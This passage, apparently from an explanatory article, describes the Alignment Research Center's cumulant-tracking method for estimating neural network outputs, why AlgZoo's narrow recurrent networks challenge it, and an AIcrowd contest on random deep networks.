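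The AlgZoo networks differ from these in three important ways. They are narrow, and Wu and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants can make estimates worse at small widths. They are recurrent, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder because the same weights act at every step. Most importantly, training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. ARC hopes to give the method advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice with each training step. But in a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher wrote that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

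ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since opened a contest to improve the estimates for random networks. It began with networks that have eight hidden layers and a width of 256, a depth at which ARC's own methods work poorly. The first main phase had closed by mid-August 2026, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a review by the participant jamesrahenry. The contest doesn't include trained networks, for which ARC still considers the problem challenging "even for tiny models".
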